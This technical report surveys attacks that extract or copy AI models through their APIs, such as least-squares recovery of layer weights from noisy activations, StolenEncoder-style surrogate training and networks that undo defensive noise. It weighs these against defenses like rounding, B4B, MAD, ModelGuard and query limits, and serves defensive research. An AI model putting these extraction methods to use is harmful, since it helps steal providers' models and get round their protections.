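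Commercial embedding services return much less. An embedding is a vector that represents a text or image, and similar items get similar vectors. Developers use embeddings mainly for search. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (Tamber, Xian and Lin, 2024) reports that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers per text and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 returns 1,024. Both companies scale each vector to a length of 1, so a typical number in an OpenAI vector has a magnitude of about 0.018. Rounding to one decimal place would turn nearly all of these numbers into zeros.

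### Calculating a layer's weights

A linear layer multiplies its inputs *x* by a matrix W to produce its outputs *y*. An attacker who has many pairs of *x* and *y* can use least squares, which finds the matrix that fits all the pairs with the smallest total squared error:

W ≈ (sum of y · xᵀ) · (sum of x · xᵀ)⁻¹

For example, a layer might have one output and two inputs, with weights 3 and −1. The provider adds an error of 0.1 or −0.1 to each output value.

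| Inputs | True output | Returned output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 1, −1 | 4 | 3.9 |
| −1, 1 | −4 | −3.9 |
| −1, −1 | −2 | −1.9 |

For these inputs, least squares multiplies each returned output by the first input and takes the average, which gives 2.95 for the first weight. Doing the same with the second input gives −0.95 for the second weight. The outputs were off by 0.1, but the weights are off by only 0.05 because the output errors partly cancel in the average.

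Now take a layer with 4,096 inputs and typical weights of 0.016, and suppose that the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1. Each output is the sum of 4,096 terms and has a standard deviation of about 1. If the provider adds noise with standard deviation *s*, and the attacker collects *n* samples, the error in each weight is about

s / √n

as long as *n* is much larger than 4,096. Every token in a prompt provides a sample, so an attacker can collect a million of them from 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The same samples serve for every output of the layer.

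Rounding to a step of *d* acts roughly like noise with a standard deviation of d/√12, because the rounding error is spread evenly between −d/2 and d/2. The table gives the attacker's error after a million samples.

| What the provider does to the outputs | Equivalent noise | Error in each weight | Share of a typical weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to one decimal | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 0.2% |
| Add noise of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.6% |
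| Round to whole numbers | 0.29 | 0.0003 | 2% |
| Add noise of 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 6% |
| Add noise of 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0016 | 10% |

To keep the error in the recovered weights at 10 percent, the provider must add noise larger than the signal, and about five times as large if the attacker has ten million samples. Rounding to whole numbers turns nearly 90 percent of the outputs into −1, 0 or 1, but the attacker still recovers the weights to within 2 percent. Even if the provider returned only the sign of each output, an attacker could recover the weights to within about 8 percent for normally distributed inputs, apart from one unknown scale factor per output.

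### Correlated inputs and noise that does not average out

Real activations are correlated, which makes some combinations of weights harder to measure. If the inputs vary only a hundredth as much in one direction as in the others, the error in the recovered weights along that direction is a hundred times as large, and the attacker needs 10,000 times as many samples to match the accuracy of the others. But such directions have little effect on a layer's output for ordinary text, so a copy with these errors would still behave much like the original.

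Least squares also requires the layer to be linear. Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, with nonlinear steps between them, and NDIF's users can read the activations of each linear layer separately. If a provider showed only the inputs and outputs of larger blocks, the attacker would need a harder method, such as Hasan and Vassilev's curvature attack, and the simple error formula would no longer apply.

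Noise on the inputs causes an error that more data does not remove. If the noise has standard deviation t, least squares underestimates every weight in this example by a factor of 1 + t². The estimates are 1 percent too small for t = 0.1, and half their true size for t = 1. An attacker who knows t can correct this by subtracting t² from each diagonal entry of the average of x · xᵀ. After the correction, the input noise only adds to the output noise, and both average out with more data.

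Repeatable noise does not help here either, because least squares averages over different prompts, whose noise is unrelated.

A provider could instead make the errors depend on the inputs in a consistent way. Suppose it calculates the returned outputs from a false matrix, in which every weight is off by about 0.0016. Each output changes by only about 0.1, but the attacker recovers the false matrix, which differs from the true one by 10 percent, however many samples they collect. Independent noise would have to be 16 times as large to have the same effect on an attacker with a million samples. But researchers would receive the same false outputs and could not average the errors away either. An attacker might also detect the false matrix by comparing the outputs with the inputs to later layers.

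### When users can change the activations

An attacker who can overwrite activations can recover W much faster. The attacker sets one input of the layer to 1,000 and the rest to zero, so the output is 1,000 times one column of W, plus noise. Dividing the output by 1,000 reduces noise of 0.1 to an error of 0.0001, so the attacker needs only one sample per column, or 4,096 for the whole matrix instead of a million.

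The provider could limit how large a value users may insert. With a limit of 10, the attacker sets every input to 10 or −10 at random. The signal is then ten times as strong as in the original example, so the attacker needs about 10,000 samples instead of a million.

NDIF's users can also run their own calculations on the activations before the service sends anything back. If a provider added noise only to the results, an attacker could have the server add up y · xᵀ over a million samples and return the total. Dividing the total by a million would reduce noise of 0.1 to 0.0000001. To prevent this, the provider would have to add noise to the activations before the user's code could read them.

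### Copying an encoder

An embedding service returns only the model's final vector, so an attacker cannot see both sides of any layer. The danger is that the attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the original. Tamber and colleagues trained such surrogates on up to 8.7 million texts and their embeddings. They estimate that the embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. On a set of search tests, the original models scored 52.5 and 52.8 out of 100, while the larger surrogates scored 46.7 and 47.1 when they encoded both the searches and the documents.

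Most of the experiments on defenses concern image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, and the basic ones date from 2022 and 2023. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, designed an attack that needs few queries:

1. Send each image in a small collection to the service once and store the returned vector.
2. Make altered versions of each image by flipping it, changing its colors or turning it gray.
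3. Train a surrogate to produce the stored vector for both the original image and its altered versions.

The third step works because encoders are usually trained to give an image and its altered versions nearly the same vector. In one test, the attack used 2,500 queries and matched the accuracy of a version that used 252,500 because it sent all the altered images to the service.

Liu and colleagues also copied an encoder that the company Clarifai sold as a service, using 5,000 queries that cost $16. They trained classifiers on the copy's vectors for four tasks, such as recognizing digits and traffic signs. These classifiers were at least 95 percent as accurate as ones that used Clarifai's vectors. Training and testing the classifiers through Clarifai's service cost $931.60.

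The researchers tested the defenses on an encoder they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It returns a vector of 512 numbers for each image. The table shows how accurately a classifier recognized 43 kinds of traffic sign with the altered vectors a customer would get from the service, and with the surrogate's vectors.

| Change to the vector | Customer (%) | Attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
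| None | 80.67 | 79.43 |
| Keep only the 100 largest numbers | 78.07 | 78.66 |
| Keep only the 10 largest numbers | 56.59 | 61.39 |
| Round to two decimals | 80.50 | 79.08 |
| Round to one decimal | 72.87 | 77.05 |
| Poison, with a total length of up to 3 | 82.43 | 71.12 |
| Poison, with up to 0.05 per number | 70.75 | 56.52 |

Rounding to one decimal lowered the customer's score by 7.8 points and the attacker's by only 2.4. The customer probably loses more because it must classify each new image from a rounded vector, while the attacker's errors average out during training and the finished surrogate produces unrounded vectors.

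The poisoning defense chooses the change that most increases the surrogate's training error. When the change had a total length of up to 3, the defense reduced the attacker's accuracy by 8 points without harming the customer, a better result than the paper's conclusion suggests. On encoders trained on two other sets of photographs, however, the same setting reduced the customer's accuracy slightly more than the attacker's. Liu and colleagues also gave the defender the attacker's exact training settings, which a real provider would not know.

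### Noise with and without an offset

Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, tested Gaussian noise against an attacker who made 9,000 queries. They describe a loss of up to 10 percent for the attacker and 1 or 2 percent for a legitimate user, but the attacker lost this much only when the noise had an average of 10 instead of 0.

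| Standard deviation of the noise | User, average 0 (%) | Attacker, average 0 (%) | User, average 10 (%) | Attacker, average 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

Noise with an average of 0 affected the user and the attacker about equally. When the average was 10, the attacker's accuracy fell by about 10 points and then hardly changed as the noise grew, so the fixed offset must have caused most of the loss. An attacker who knew this could subtract the average of all the returned vectors to remove the offset, as with logits. Dziedzic and colleagues tested only an attacker who did not adapt to the defense.

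They also tried replacing a vector with large random numbers whenever it was very similar to an earlier one. This targets attackers who send several altered versions of each image. The accuracy of one such attacker fell from 53.1 to 41.2 percent, while a legitimate user's fell from 66.9 to 65.4 percent. However, their simpler attack reached 66.3 percent without altered versions, and StolenEncoder never sends its altered versions to the service, so neither attack would trigger the defense.

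### Noise that grows with an account's coverage

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, proposed a way to add noise mainly to attackers' answers. A customer who wants to classify house numbers sends similar images, whose vectors lie close together. An attacker who wants to copy the whole encoder needs vectors from everywhere. B4B divides the space of possible vectors into 4,096 regions, called buckets, and counts how many of them an account's answers have reached. If *c* is that number as a share of all the buckets, the noise has a standard deviation of about

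10^(7.5c − 6)

with the settings in the main experiment. An account that has reached 30 percent of the buckets gets noise of 0.0002, one at 50 percent gets 0.006, and one at 80 percent gets 1. Customers with a single task stayed below 30 percent after 50,000 queries, while an attacker who sent varied photographs reached 80 percent after about 100,000.

This worked much better than fixed noise. A customer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.41 to 90.24 percent, while the accuracy of an attacker with 100,000 queries fell from 68.1 to 12.01 percent, barely better than guessing. Splitting the queries between two accounts raised the attacker's accuracy to 39.56 percent.

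An attacker who made 50,000 queries reached 35.72 percent accuracy, three times that of an attacker who made 100,000. Someone who knew about the defense would therefore stop early or discard the later, noisier answers. Repeating a query also doesn't increase the noise, because it reaches no new buckets. If the defense adds new noise to each answer, the attacker can therefore repeat a query and average out the noise.

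It is unclear how well the settings would suit another encoder. Dubiński and colleagues write that noise of about 0.5 made customers' classifiers no more accurate than guessing, but also that noise of 10 lowered accuracy by 15 to just over 40 percent. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the two tests applied the noise differently.

### Undoing the changes

Attackers can also repair altered vectors before using them. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) train 128 encoders of their own and apply common defenses to them to get pairs of clean and altered vectors. They use these pairs to train one set of networks to recognize which defense a service uses and another to turn altered vectors back into clean ones. The attacker then repairs each vector from the service and trains the surrogate as usual.

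Adding this step to the StolenEncoder attack on a CIFAR-10 encoder raised the surrogate's accuracy under all three defenses they tried.

| Defense | Without repair (%) | With repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the largest numbers | 63.55 | 76.12 |
| Round | 64.57 | 77.23 |
| Add Gaussian noise | 62.33 | 78.59 |

The repair needs no extra queries to the service. It mainly required about six hours of training on two consumer graphics cards, and the attacker can reuse the trained networks against other encoders. When Ren and colleagues trained it only on the first two defenses, it still raised accuracy against noise from 60.66 to 71.24 percent. Their main tests did not include B4B, whose noise changes as the attacker makes more queries.

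Retraining also defeated noise and rounding in an experiment on a different kind of theft. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) concerns attackers who read the text in a private image from the vectors that a model, Gemma 4, computes from it. After the defender added noise equal to a tenth of the vectors' standard deviation, an attacker who retrained on the noisy vectors still read 95 percent of the characters correctly. When the defender rounded each number to 3 bits, the attacker read 96 percent correctly. When the defender divided the image into a coarser grid, which removes detail from the vectors, the attacker could not read any of the 24 test items in full.

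### What researchers lose

None of these experiments measures both theft and the harm to research on a model's inner workings. The legitimate users in the encoder studies train ordinary classifiers. Two studies of sparse autoencoders, a common research tool, concern compressed models instead of altered answers. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) examines whether the tool still works after compression. The title of *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes a problem that also applies to defenses, since a provider that checks only the quality of the model's text may overlook damage to what researchers study. But compression changes the model itself, while a defense may change only what the user sees, so the amount of damage could be quite different.

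Simple calculations give a rough idea of the drawbacks. A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property, such as whether the model treats a statement as true, from an activation vector's position along one direction. Suppose true statements average 1 along this direction and false ones average −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares the probe's accuracy on single statements with the error of an attacker who collects a million samples of the same altered outputs from the 4,096-input layer.

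| What the provider does to the outputs | Attacker's error in each weight | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | close to 0 | 97.7% |
| Round to one decimal | 0.2% | 97.7% |
| Round to whole numbers | 2% | 96% |
| Add noise of 1 | 6% | 81% |
| Add noise of 1.6 | 10% | 72% |

Noise that keeps the attacker's error at 10 percent makes the probe misclassify more than a quarter of the statements. But it hardly affects a researcher who only wants to know whether true and false statements differ on average. With 10,000 statements of each kind, noise of 1.6 leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02 in a difference of 2.

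Sparse autoencoders are more sensitive. They describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands, and a feature counts as active when the vector extends far enough in its direction. With 16,000 features and a threshold of 0.3, noise of 0.1 would push about 22 inactive features over the threshold on every input. These false features differ from one input to the next, so a researcher could still tell which features are more common in, say, medical texts, but couldn't reliably claim that the model used a certain feature on a particular prompt.

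A researcher can average away fresh noise by repeating the same query, but not repeatable noise, which is identical each time. Repeatable noise is the stronger defense when added to logits, but when added to activations it mainly hurts research on single inputs.

Repairing the vectors, as Ren and colleagues do, would not solve the researcher's problem, because the repair network fills in likely values based on other encoders. The repaired vectors are good enough for training a surrogate, but they are not evidence of what the model computed.

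The more selective defenses could affect researchers as well as attackers. Training a sparse autoencoder requires activations from a wide range of texts, and B4B adds more noise when an account's queries cover a wide range. To stop attackers from combining accounts, B4B also applies a different secret transformation to each account's vectors, so a probe trained through one researcher's account would not work through another's.

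Replacing similar vectors with random numbers would interfere with activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. The two prompts often produce very similar vectors, which would trigger the defense.

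However, researchers can patch activations without seeing them. On a service like NDIF, the server can copy the vector from one run to the other and return only the change in a single logit. A provider could allow this without releasing the vectors needed for least squares, but users could then run only the experiments the provider had planned for.

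## Predictions altered to spoil a copy's training

A provider can alter the probabilities it returns to mislead a surrogate during training. In early tests on image classifiers, this prediction poisoning lowered surrogates' accuracy by more than 20 points, but attackers who know the method can undo much of the damage. A newer defense, ModelGuard, resists such attackers better, though only about as well as returning only the predicted class. Its designers claim that it also protects the weights, but they did not test this, and the algebra suggests that neither ModelGuard nor the original method would stop the rank attack. Similar defenses for language models that return only text have so far had little effect on surrogates' test scores.

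### Turning the surrogate's gradient

An attacker trains a surrogate in small steps that move its probabilities toward the returned ones, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) proposed maximizing angular deviation (MAD), a method that alters the returned probabilities to turn this direction as far as possible from the one the original probabilities would give.

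Let y be the true probabilities for an input and ỹ the ones the provider returns. G is a matrix with one row per class, which gives the change in the surrogate's weights that most raises the log-probability of that class. Training on y moves the weights in the direction Gᵀy, the sum of these rows weighted by the probabilities. The provider looks for the ỹ that solves

maximize ‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

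subject to ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε

where ỹ must also be a valid set of probabilities. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, so the expression depends only on the angle between them. The distortion, ‖ỹ − y‖₁, adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Moving half of the probability to other classes gives a distortion of 1, and the largest possible value is 2.

The provider can't calculate G exactly, because it doesn't have the attacker's surrogate. Orekondy and colleagues used a stand-in network and got the best results when its weights were random. They then solved the problem approximately:

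1. For each class, calculate the angle that would result from giving that class a probability of 1.
2. Choose the class with the largest angle.
3. Move the true answer toward that class until the distortion reaches ε.

Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck. For simplicity, suppose the copy has only three adjustable numbers, one logit per class, and currently gives each class a probability of 1/3. A training step changes each logit in proportion to the returned probability minus 1/3. Assigning all the probability to cat, dog or truck would produce an update at an angle of 23, 97 or 143 degrees, respectively, to the update from the original probabilities. The provider therefore moves its answer toward truck, the class with the largest angle.

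| Distortion | Cat | Dog | Truck | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0° |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 50° |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 122° |

With a distortion of 0.45, the surrogate learns in a poor direction, but the user still sees cat as the most likely class. With 0.9, the surrogate's step points partly backwards, and the user gets the wrong class.

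This procedure does not always find the best answer. In *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), Mazeika, Li and Forsyth minimize the inner product of the two steps instead of maximizing the angle, and their algorithm provably finds the optimum. The inner product measures how far the surrogate's step moves it in the true direction. In the example, it is 0.127 for the true answer and 0.037 for MAD's answer with a distortion of 0.45. The best answer with the same distortion moves 0.225 from cat to truck and leaves dog at 0.3, which lowers the inner product to 0.014.

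### What the surrogates and the users lost

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks, each of which used 50,000 queries. The strongest attack, Knockoff Nets, sends ordinary photographs that need not resemble the classifier's training data. JB-top3 starts with a few suitable images and generates altered versions of them. The table gives results for classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 200 bird species (CUB200).

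| Classifier | Attack | Surrogate, no defense (%) | Surrogate, MAD (%) | Classifier's own loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JB-top3 | 87.3 | 35.7 | under 1 |
| MNIST | Knockoff Nets | 99.1 | 69.8 | under 1 |
| CUB200 | Knockoff Nets | 65.1 | 41.9 | 2 |

Random changes were far less efficient. In one comparison, noise strong enough to push the surrogate's accuracy below 70 percent reduced the classifier's own accuracy to 56.4 percent, while MAD lowered it by about 1 point. Orekondy and colleagues estimate that an attacker facing MAD needs ten to a hundred times as many queries to get the same result.

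In a separate experiment, the defender could see the surrogate's exact weights. A distortion of 0.5 then turned the gradient by an average of 15.9 degrees, a distortion of 1 by 24.9 degrees, and the maximum of 2 by 114.7 degrees. A step that is 25 degrees off still makes 91 percent as much progress as a correct step of the same length. At settings a provider could use, MAD therefore slows the surrogate's training more than it reverses it.

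The defense lowers the classifier's accuracy only slightly, but it makes the probabilities much less useful. On MNIST, pushing the Knockoff surrogate below 80 percent accuracy took a distortion of 0.95. If the classifier is certain that an image shows a 7, this distortion changes its output from 100 percent for 7 to about 52 percent for 7 and 48 percent for some other digit. The top class is still 7, so accuracy doesn't change. But a user who sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have to send nearly every case.

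A provider can forbid any change to the top class, which keeps the accuracy score the same. Lee and colleagues had already proposed such a defense in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018). An attacker can respond by ignoring the probabilities and training on the top class alone. On CIFAR-10, this almost fully restored the surrogate's accuracy against both Lee's defense and the label-preserving version of MAD. Against the original MAD, the surrogate was still 9 points less accurate because some of the labels were wrong.

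### False answers to unusual inputs

MAD distorts the answers to every query. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed distorting only those that look like an attacker's. Attackers often lack images like the ones the classifier learned from and send others instead, and the classifier is usually less confident about these. The defense returns

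ỹ = (1 − α) · (true answer) + α · (false answer)

where α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(p − τ))), p is the classifier's highest probability and τ is a threshold. The false answers come from a second network that the provider trains to be wrong. Because of the factor of 1,000, α works almost like a switch. If τ is 0.7, an input with p = 0.71 gets the true answer almost unchanged, and one with p = 0.69 gets the false answer.

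On a set of 17 kinds of flower, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 14.3 percent, compared with 63.6 percent under MAD. At these settings, both defenses lowered the classifier's own accuracy from 98.2 to about 91 percent. Kariyappa and Qureshi also report cases in which the surrogate lost up to 40 points while the classifier lost less than half a point. The classifier's loss depends on the threshold. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the strictest of three settings reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.56 to 85.14 percent.

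The defense does nothing against an attacker who has suitable images, because inputs that the model classifies confidently get true answers. An attacker without such images could keep only the confident answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that this would take many more queries, and that the provider could make true and false answers look equally confident, but they tested neither claim. Making true answers less confident would also make them less useful to ordinary users.

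Researchers who study how a classifier handles unfamiliar images would get most of their answers from the second network, with no sign that those answers were false.

### Training a network to repair the answers

In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested both defenses against attackers who try to restore the true probabilities before training. One of these attacks, D-DAE by Chen and colleagues, resembles the repair of altered embeddings in BESA. The attacker trains 20 small classifiers, applies the provider's defense to their answers, and trains a repair network on the million resulting pairs of altered and clean answers.

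The table shows the accuracy of surrogates trained on 50,000 answers. Tang and colleagues used the label-preserving version of MAD with a distortion of up to 1.

| Classifier | No defense (%) | MAD (%) | MAD, D-DAE repair (%) | MAD, idealized repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.00 | 66.20 | 80.16 | 82.80 |
| CUB200 | 71.28 | 49.90 | 60.94 | 71.16 |
| CIFAR100 | 65.96 | 59.37 | 63.09 | 65.25 |
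| CIFAR10 | 87.32 | 83.61 | 84.82 | 87.20 |

D-DAE recovered between a third and five sixths of the accuracy lost to MAD. For this, the attacker needs only computing time and knowledge of the defense, not extra queries.

The last column is less convincing. In the idealized attack, which Tang and colleagues call Partial Bayes, the attacker builds a table of possible clean answers and their altered forms. For each altered answer, the attacker averages the clean versions of the matching entries. A complete table would be far too large, so Tang and colleagues filled theirs with 20 random variations of each of the model's actual clean answers, which no real attacker has. They point out that the attacker isn't told which clean answer belongs to which image. But if few clean answers lead to the same altered one, the matching entries will mostly be variations of the right answer.

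The results for adaptive misinformation suggest that this happened. Its false answers should reveal very little about the true ones, yet the idealized attack brought the Caltech256 surrogate to 82.78 percent, almost the same as with no defense. D-DAE reached 77.38 percent. On CUB200, D-DAE lowered the surrogate from 52.09 percent without any repair to 39.09 percent. Adaptive misinformation may therefore be stronger against real attackers than the paper's worst-case figures imply.

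### Returning an earlier answer

Tang and colleagues' own defense, ModelGuard-S, gives many different inputs the same answer, so that no repair can tell them apart. For each class, the provider keeps a list of earlier answers in which that class came first:

1. Calculate the true probabilities and find the top class.
2. Search that class's list for answers within a distortion of ε.
3. If there are any, return the oldest.
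4. If there are none, return the true answer and add it to the list.

Suppose the list for cat starts with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and ε is 0.5. If a later image has true probabilities of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), their distance from the listed ones is 0.4, which is less than ε, so the user receives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The attacker knows only that the true probabilities are close to these.

The provider returns the oldest match rather than the closest so that, as with repeatable noise, repeating a query gives the same answer. The closest match can change as the list grows, and the attacker learns something from each change. When Tang and colleagues tried the closest match on Caltech256, repeating 50,000 queries changed 2,335 of the answers. Averaging the two answers for each of those images reduced the attacker's error on them by about a third.

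The next table gives the highest surrogate accuracy that any attack reached, including the idealized one. The distortion limit for ModelGuard-S is 1.

| Classifier | No defense (%) | ModelGuard-S (%) | Only the top class returned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.00 | 75.17 | 75.81 |
| CUB200 | 71.28 | 55.56 | 53.33 |
| CIFAR100 | 65.96 | 59.74 | 61.19 |
| CIFAR10 | 87.86 | 85.36 | 86.16 |

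ModelGuard-S lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by 2.5 to 15.7 points. These figures are more trustworthy than the earlier ones for MAD because the tests included such a strong attack. Returning only the top class gives about the same protection, but ModelGuard-S leaves users some information about confidence.

To measure how much information the altered predictions keep, Tang and colleagues used the highest probability to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Their score is the chance that a familiar image gets a higher value than an unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score stayed at 0.8 or above for distortions up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above for distortions up to 1.5. Returning only the top class gives exactly 0.5. At the limit of 1 in the table, users can still make rough distinctions of this kind, but they can't rely on the individual numbers,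 since up to half of the probability may have been moved to other classes.

### Whether poisoning protects the weights

Orekondy and colleagues say that their work concerns copied functionality. Tang and colleagues claim more, that ModelGuard also defends against theft of the parameters. They base this on an inequality for a surrogate with the same architecture as the original:

‖w′ − w‖² ≥ (2/M) · (L′ − L)

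Here w is the original's weights and w′ is the surrogate's. L′ − L is the extra error the surrogate makes in predicting the original's true answers, and M limits how abruptly the error can change with the weights. So if the surrogate's answers are wrong, its weights must differ from the original's.

That is true when the assumption about M holds, though Tang and colleagues concede that neural networks may not satisfy it. To show that the attacker's answers will stay wrong, they need a second result, which is that no method can restore the clean answers more accurately than the remaining uncertainty about them allows. But this lower limit on the error becomes zero once the attacker has more numbers than the model has weights. The formula depends on the volume of the possible sets of answers, and because the weights then determine all the answers together, those sets form a thin surface with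 no volume. In the Caltech256 test, the attacker had at most 12.8 million numbers, fewer than the roughly 25 million weights in the classifier, a ResNet50. But the paper's threat model allows unlimited queries.

The experiments can't settle the matter either. Tang and colleagues measured the surrogates' accuracy and how often their labels agreed with the original's, but didn't compare weights. The rank attack would have failed on their classifiers even without a defense, because it needs more classes than the last layer has inputs. ResNet50's last layer has 2,048 inputs, and none of the classifiers had many more than 256 classes.

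MAD mixes the true answer with a single class, so it multiplies the probabilities of all the other classes by the same factor, 1 − α. In the three-class example, cat is exactly twice as likely as dog in every row of the table. The logprobs of all classes except one shift by the same amount, and the equation-solving attacker already cancels such shifts by subtracting an average.

If a provider applied MAD with ε = 1 to LLaMA 7B and returned all 32,000 logprobs, the poisoned token would always receive a probability of at least one half. An attacker with 5,000 prompts could note the top token for each and remove those tokens from the whole matrix. At least 27,000 tokens would remain with exact values, far more than the 4,096 the rank attack needs. MAD would also be impractical because the provider would need to compute a separate gradient for each of the 32,000 tokens every time the model generated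 one.

ModelGuard-S should fail against the rank attack too. Every answer it returns is the model's true answer to some input, though perhaps not the user's. The returned logit vectors therefore lie in the same *h*-dimensional space, and the attack doesn't depend on which prompt produced them. Since each top token has its own list, prompts that lead to a few thousand different top tokens would provide enough different vectors.

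ModelGuard-S would do better against the kink attacks on small networks, because it would nearly always return the same answer after a tiny change to the input, as very coarse rounding does. The attacker would have to use the slower hard-label methods. MAD would not have this effect on a classifier with three or more classes, because the logprob difference between two unpoisoned classes stays exact. Adaptive misinformation leaves the answers almost unchanged for inputs classified with high confidence, so an attacker could look for kinks near those inputs.

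All of this follows from the published formulas, not from experiments. A provider could poison its answers to disrupt equation solving, but it would have to alter most of the values unpredictably, as the keyed noise of Boyle and colleagues does.

### Defenses for models that return only text

Many language models return no probabilities, so their providers can poison only the text. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to do this. In antidistillation sampling, the provider uses gradients from a stand-in model to choose tokens that should harm a surrogate's training. DOGe trains the model's last layer so that the model produces text that misleads surrogates. In Trace Rewriting, a model rewrites each complete answer before the provider releases it.

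The original model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the surrogates started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Each attack used 1,000 queries. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the original's answers, QEDKS writes follow-up questions to get more informative answers, and SODA trains the surrogate to prefer the original's answers to its own. The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

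| Attack | No defense (%) | Antidistillation sampling (%) | DOGe (%) | Trace Rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |

Only antidistillation sampling had a clear effect, and only against QEDKS, where it lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 3.5 points and made its answers much less similar to the original's. The other changes in accuracy were about 1 point or less, and two surrogates improved. Liu and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varies between repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

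These scores are also not very sensitive to poisoning. In the same benchmark's tests of undefended Llama models, SeqKD surrogates scored 60.70 percent after 100 queries and 60.54 percent after 10,000. A hundred times as many answers didn't raise the score, so the surrogate probably had most of these abilities before the attack, and a defense could not have removed them. Poisoning could still have a larger effect on skills that the surrogate can learn only from the original.

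An attacker might try to remove the poison by rewriting the text before training. Liu and colleagues tested rewriting only against a different kind of defense, in which the provider hides a statistical signal in its answers to identify copies later. They paraphrased the answers with another model, which lowered the surrogates' accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, or translated them into French and back, which lowered it by 5 to 11 points. Both methods also made the surrogates less similar to the original. Rewriting could therefore harm a surrogate more than the poison does, and an attacker facing any of these three defenses would probably do better to train on the altered text as it is.

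## Query limits per account

A provider can give exact answers but limit how many each account gets. A strict limit could delay an attack from a single account for years, but attackers can open thousands of accounts, as companies copying Claude did in 2026, according to its developer, Anthropic. Some answers also reveal much more than others, which a query count doesn't reflect. Providers can look for suspicious patterns across accounts or make answers harder to get as a user learns more, but some research produces the same patterns and needs as many answers as an attack. Limits work much better for a small group of researchers whose identities the provider has checked.

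### How long an attack takes

Carlini and colleagues needed under 40 million queries to find the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. If each account were limited to 10,000 queries a day, sending 40 million would take one account 4,000 days, or about eleven years, but a thousand accounts could do it in four days.

An efficient attacker could probably use far fewer queries. If the dimension is 4,096, as Finlayson and colleagues guessed, reading about 4,100 tokens on each of 4,100 prompts would have taken about 4.2 million queries under OpenAI's old rules, at four tokens per query. That would take one account 420 days, or a thousand accounts ten hours.

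With *A* accounts and a daily limit of *L*, an attack that needs *Q* queries takes

Q / (A · L) days

If the provider halves the limit per account, *L*, an attacker can double the number of accounts, *A*, and finish on the same day, while a researcher with one account has to wait twice as long. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account. If a fake account cost $5, a thousand of them would cost $5,000, which is 25 times the $200 cost of the queries to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

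### The least an attacker must download

Nobody knows how to recover all the weights of a large language model from its answers, but any method would need answers that carry at least as much information as the weights. For a trillion 8-bit weights that can't be compressed, that is 8 × 10¹² bits.

Twenty logprobs of 16 bits each carry 320 bits per token, so the attacker needs at least 25 billion tokens. The identities of the 20 tokens could add about as much information, which would roughly halve this number. An activation vector of 8,192 numbers carries 131,072 bits at the same precision, so the attacker needs at least about 61 million vectors. If the service returns only text and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits.

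| What one answer contains | Bits | Minimum number of answers | Time for one account at 10,000 answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token of text | 17 | 480 billion | 130,000 years |
| 20 logprobs for one token | 320 | 25 billion | 6,800 years |
| One activation vector | 131,072 | 61 million | 17 years |
| Activation vectors for 1,000 tokens | 131 million | 61,000 | 6 days |

These numbers are minimums. A real attack would need more answers, because answers overlap heavily in the information they reveal. Even with enough information, the attacker would still have to calculate the weights from it. The minimums could be lower than the table suggests, because weights can be compressed somewhat. Providers often store them in 4 bits without much harm to the model, and an attacker who accepted that precision would need half as many answers.

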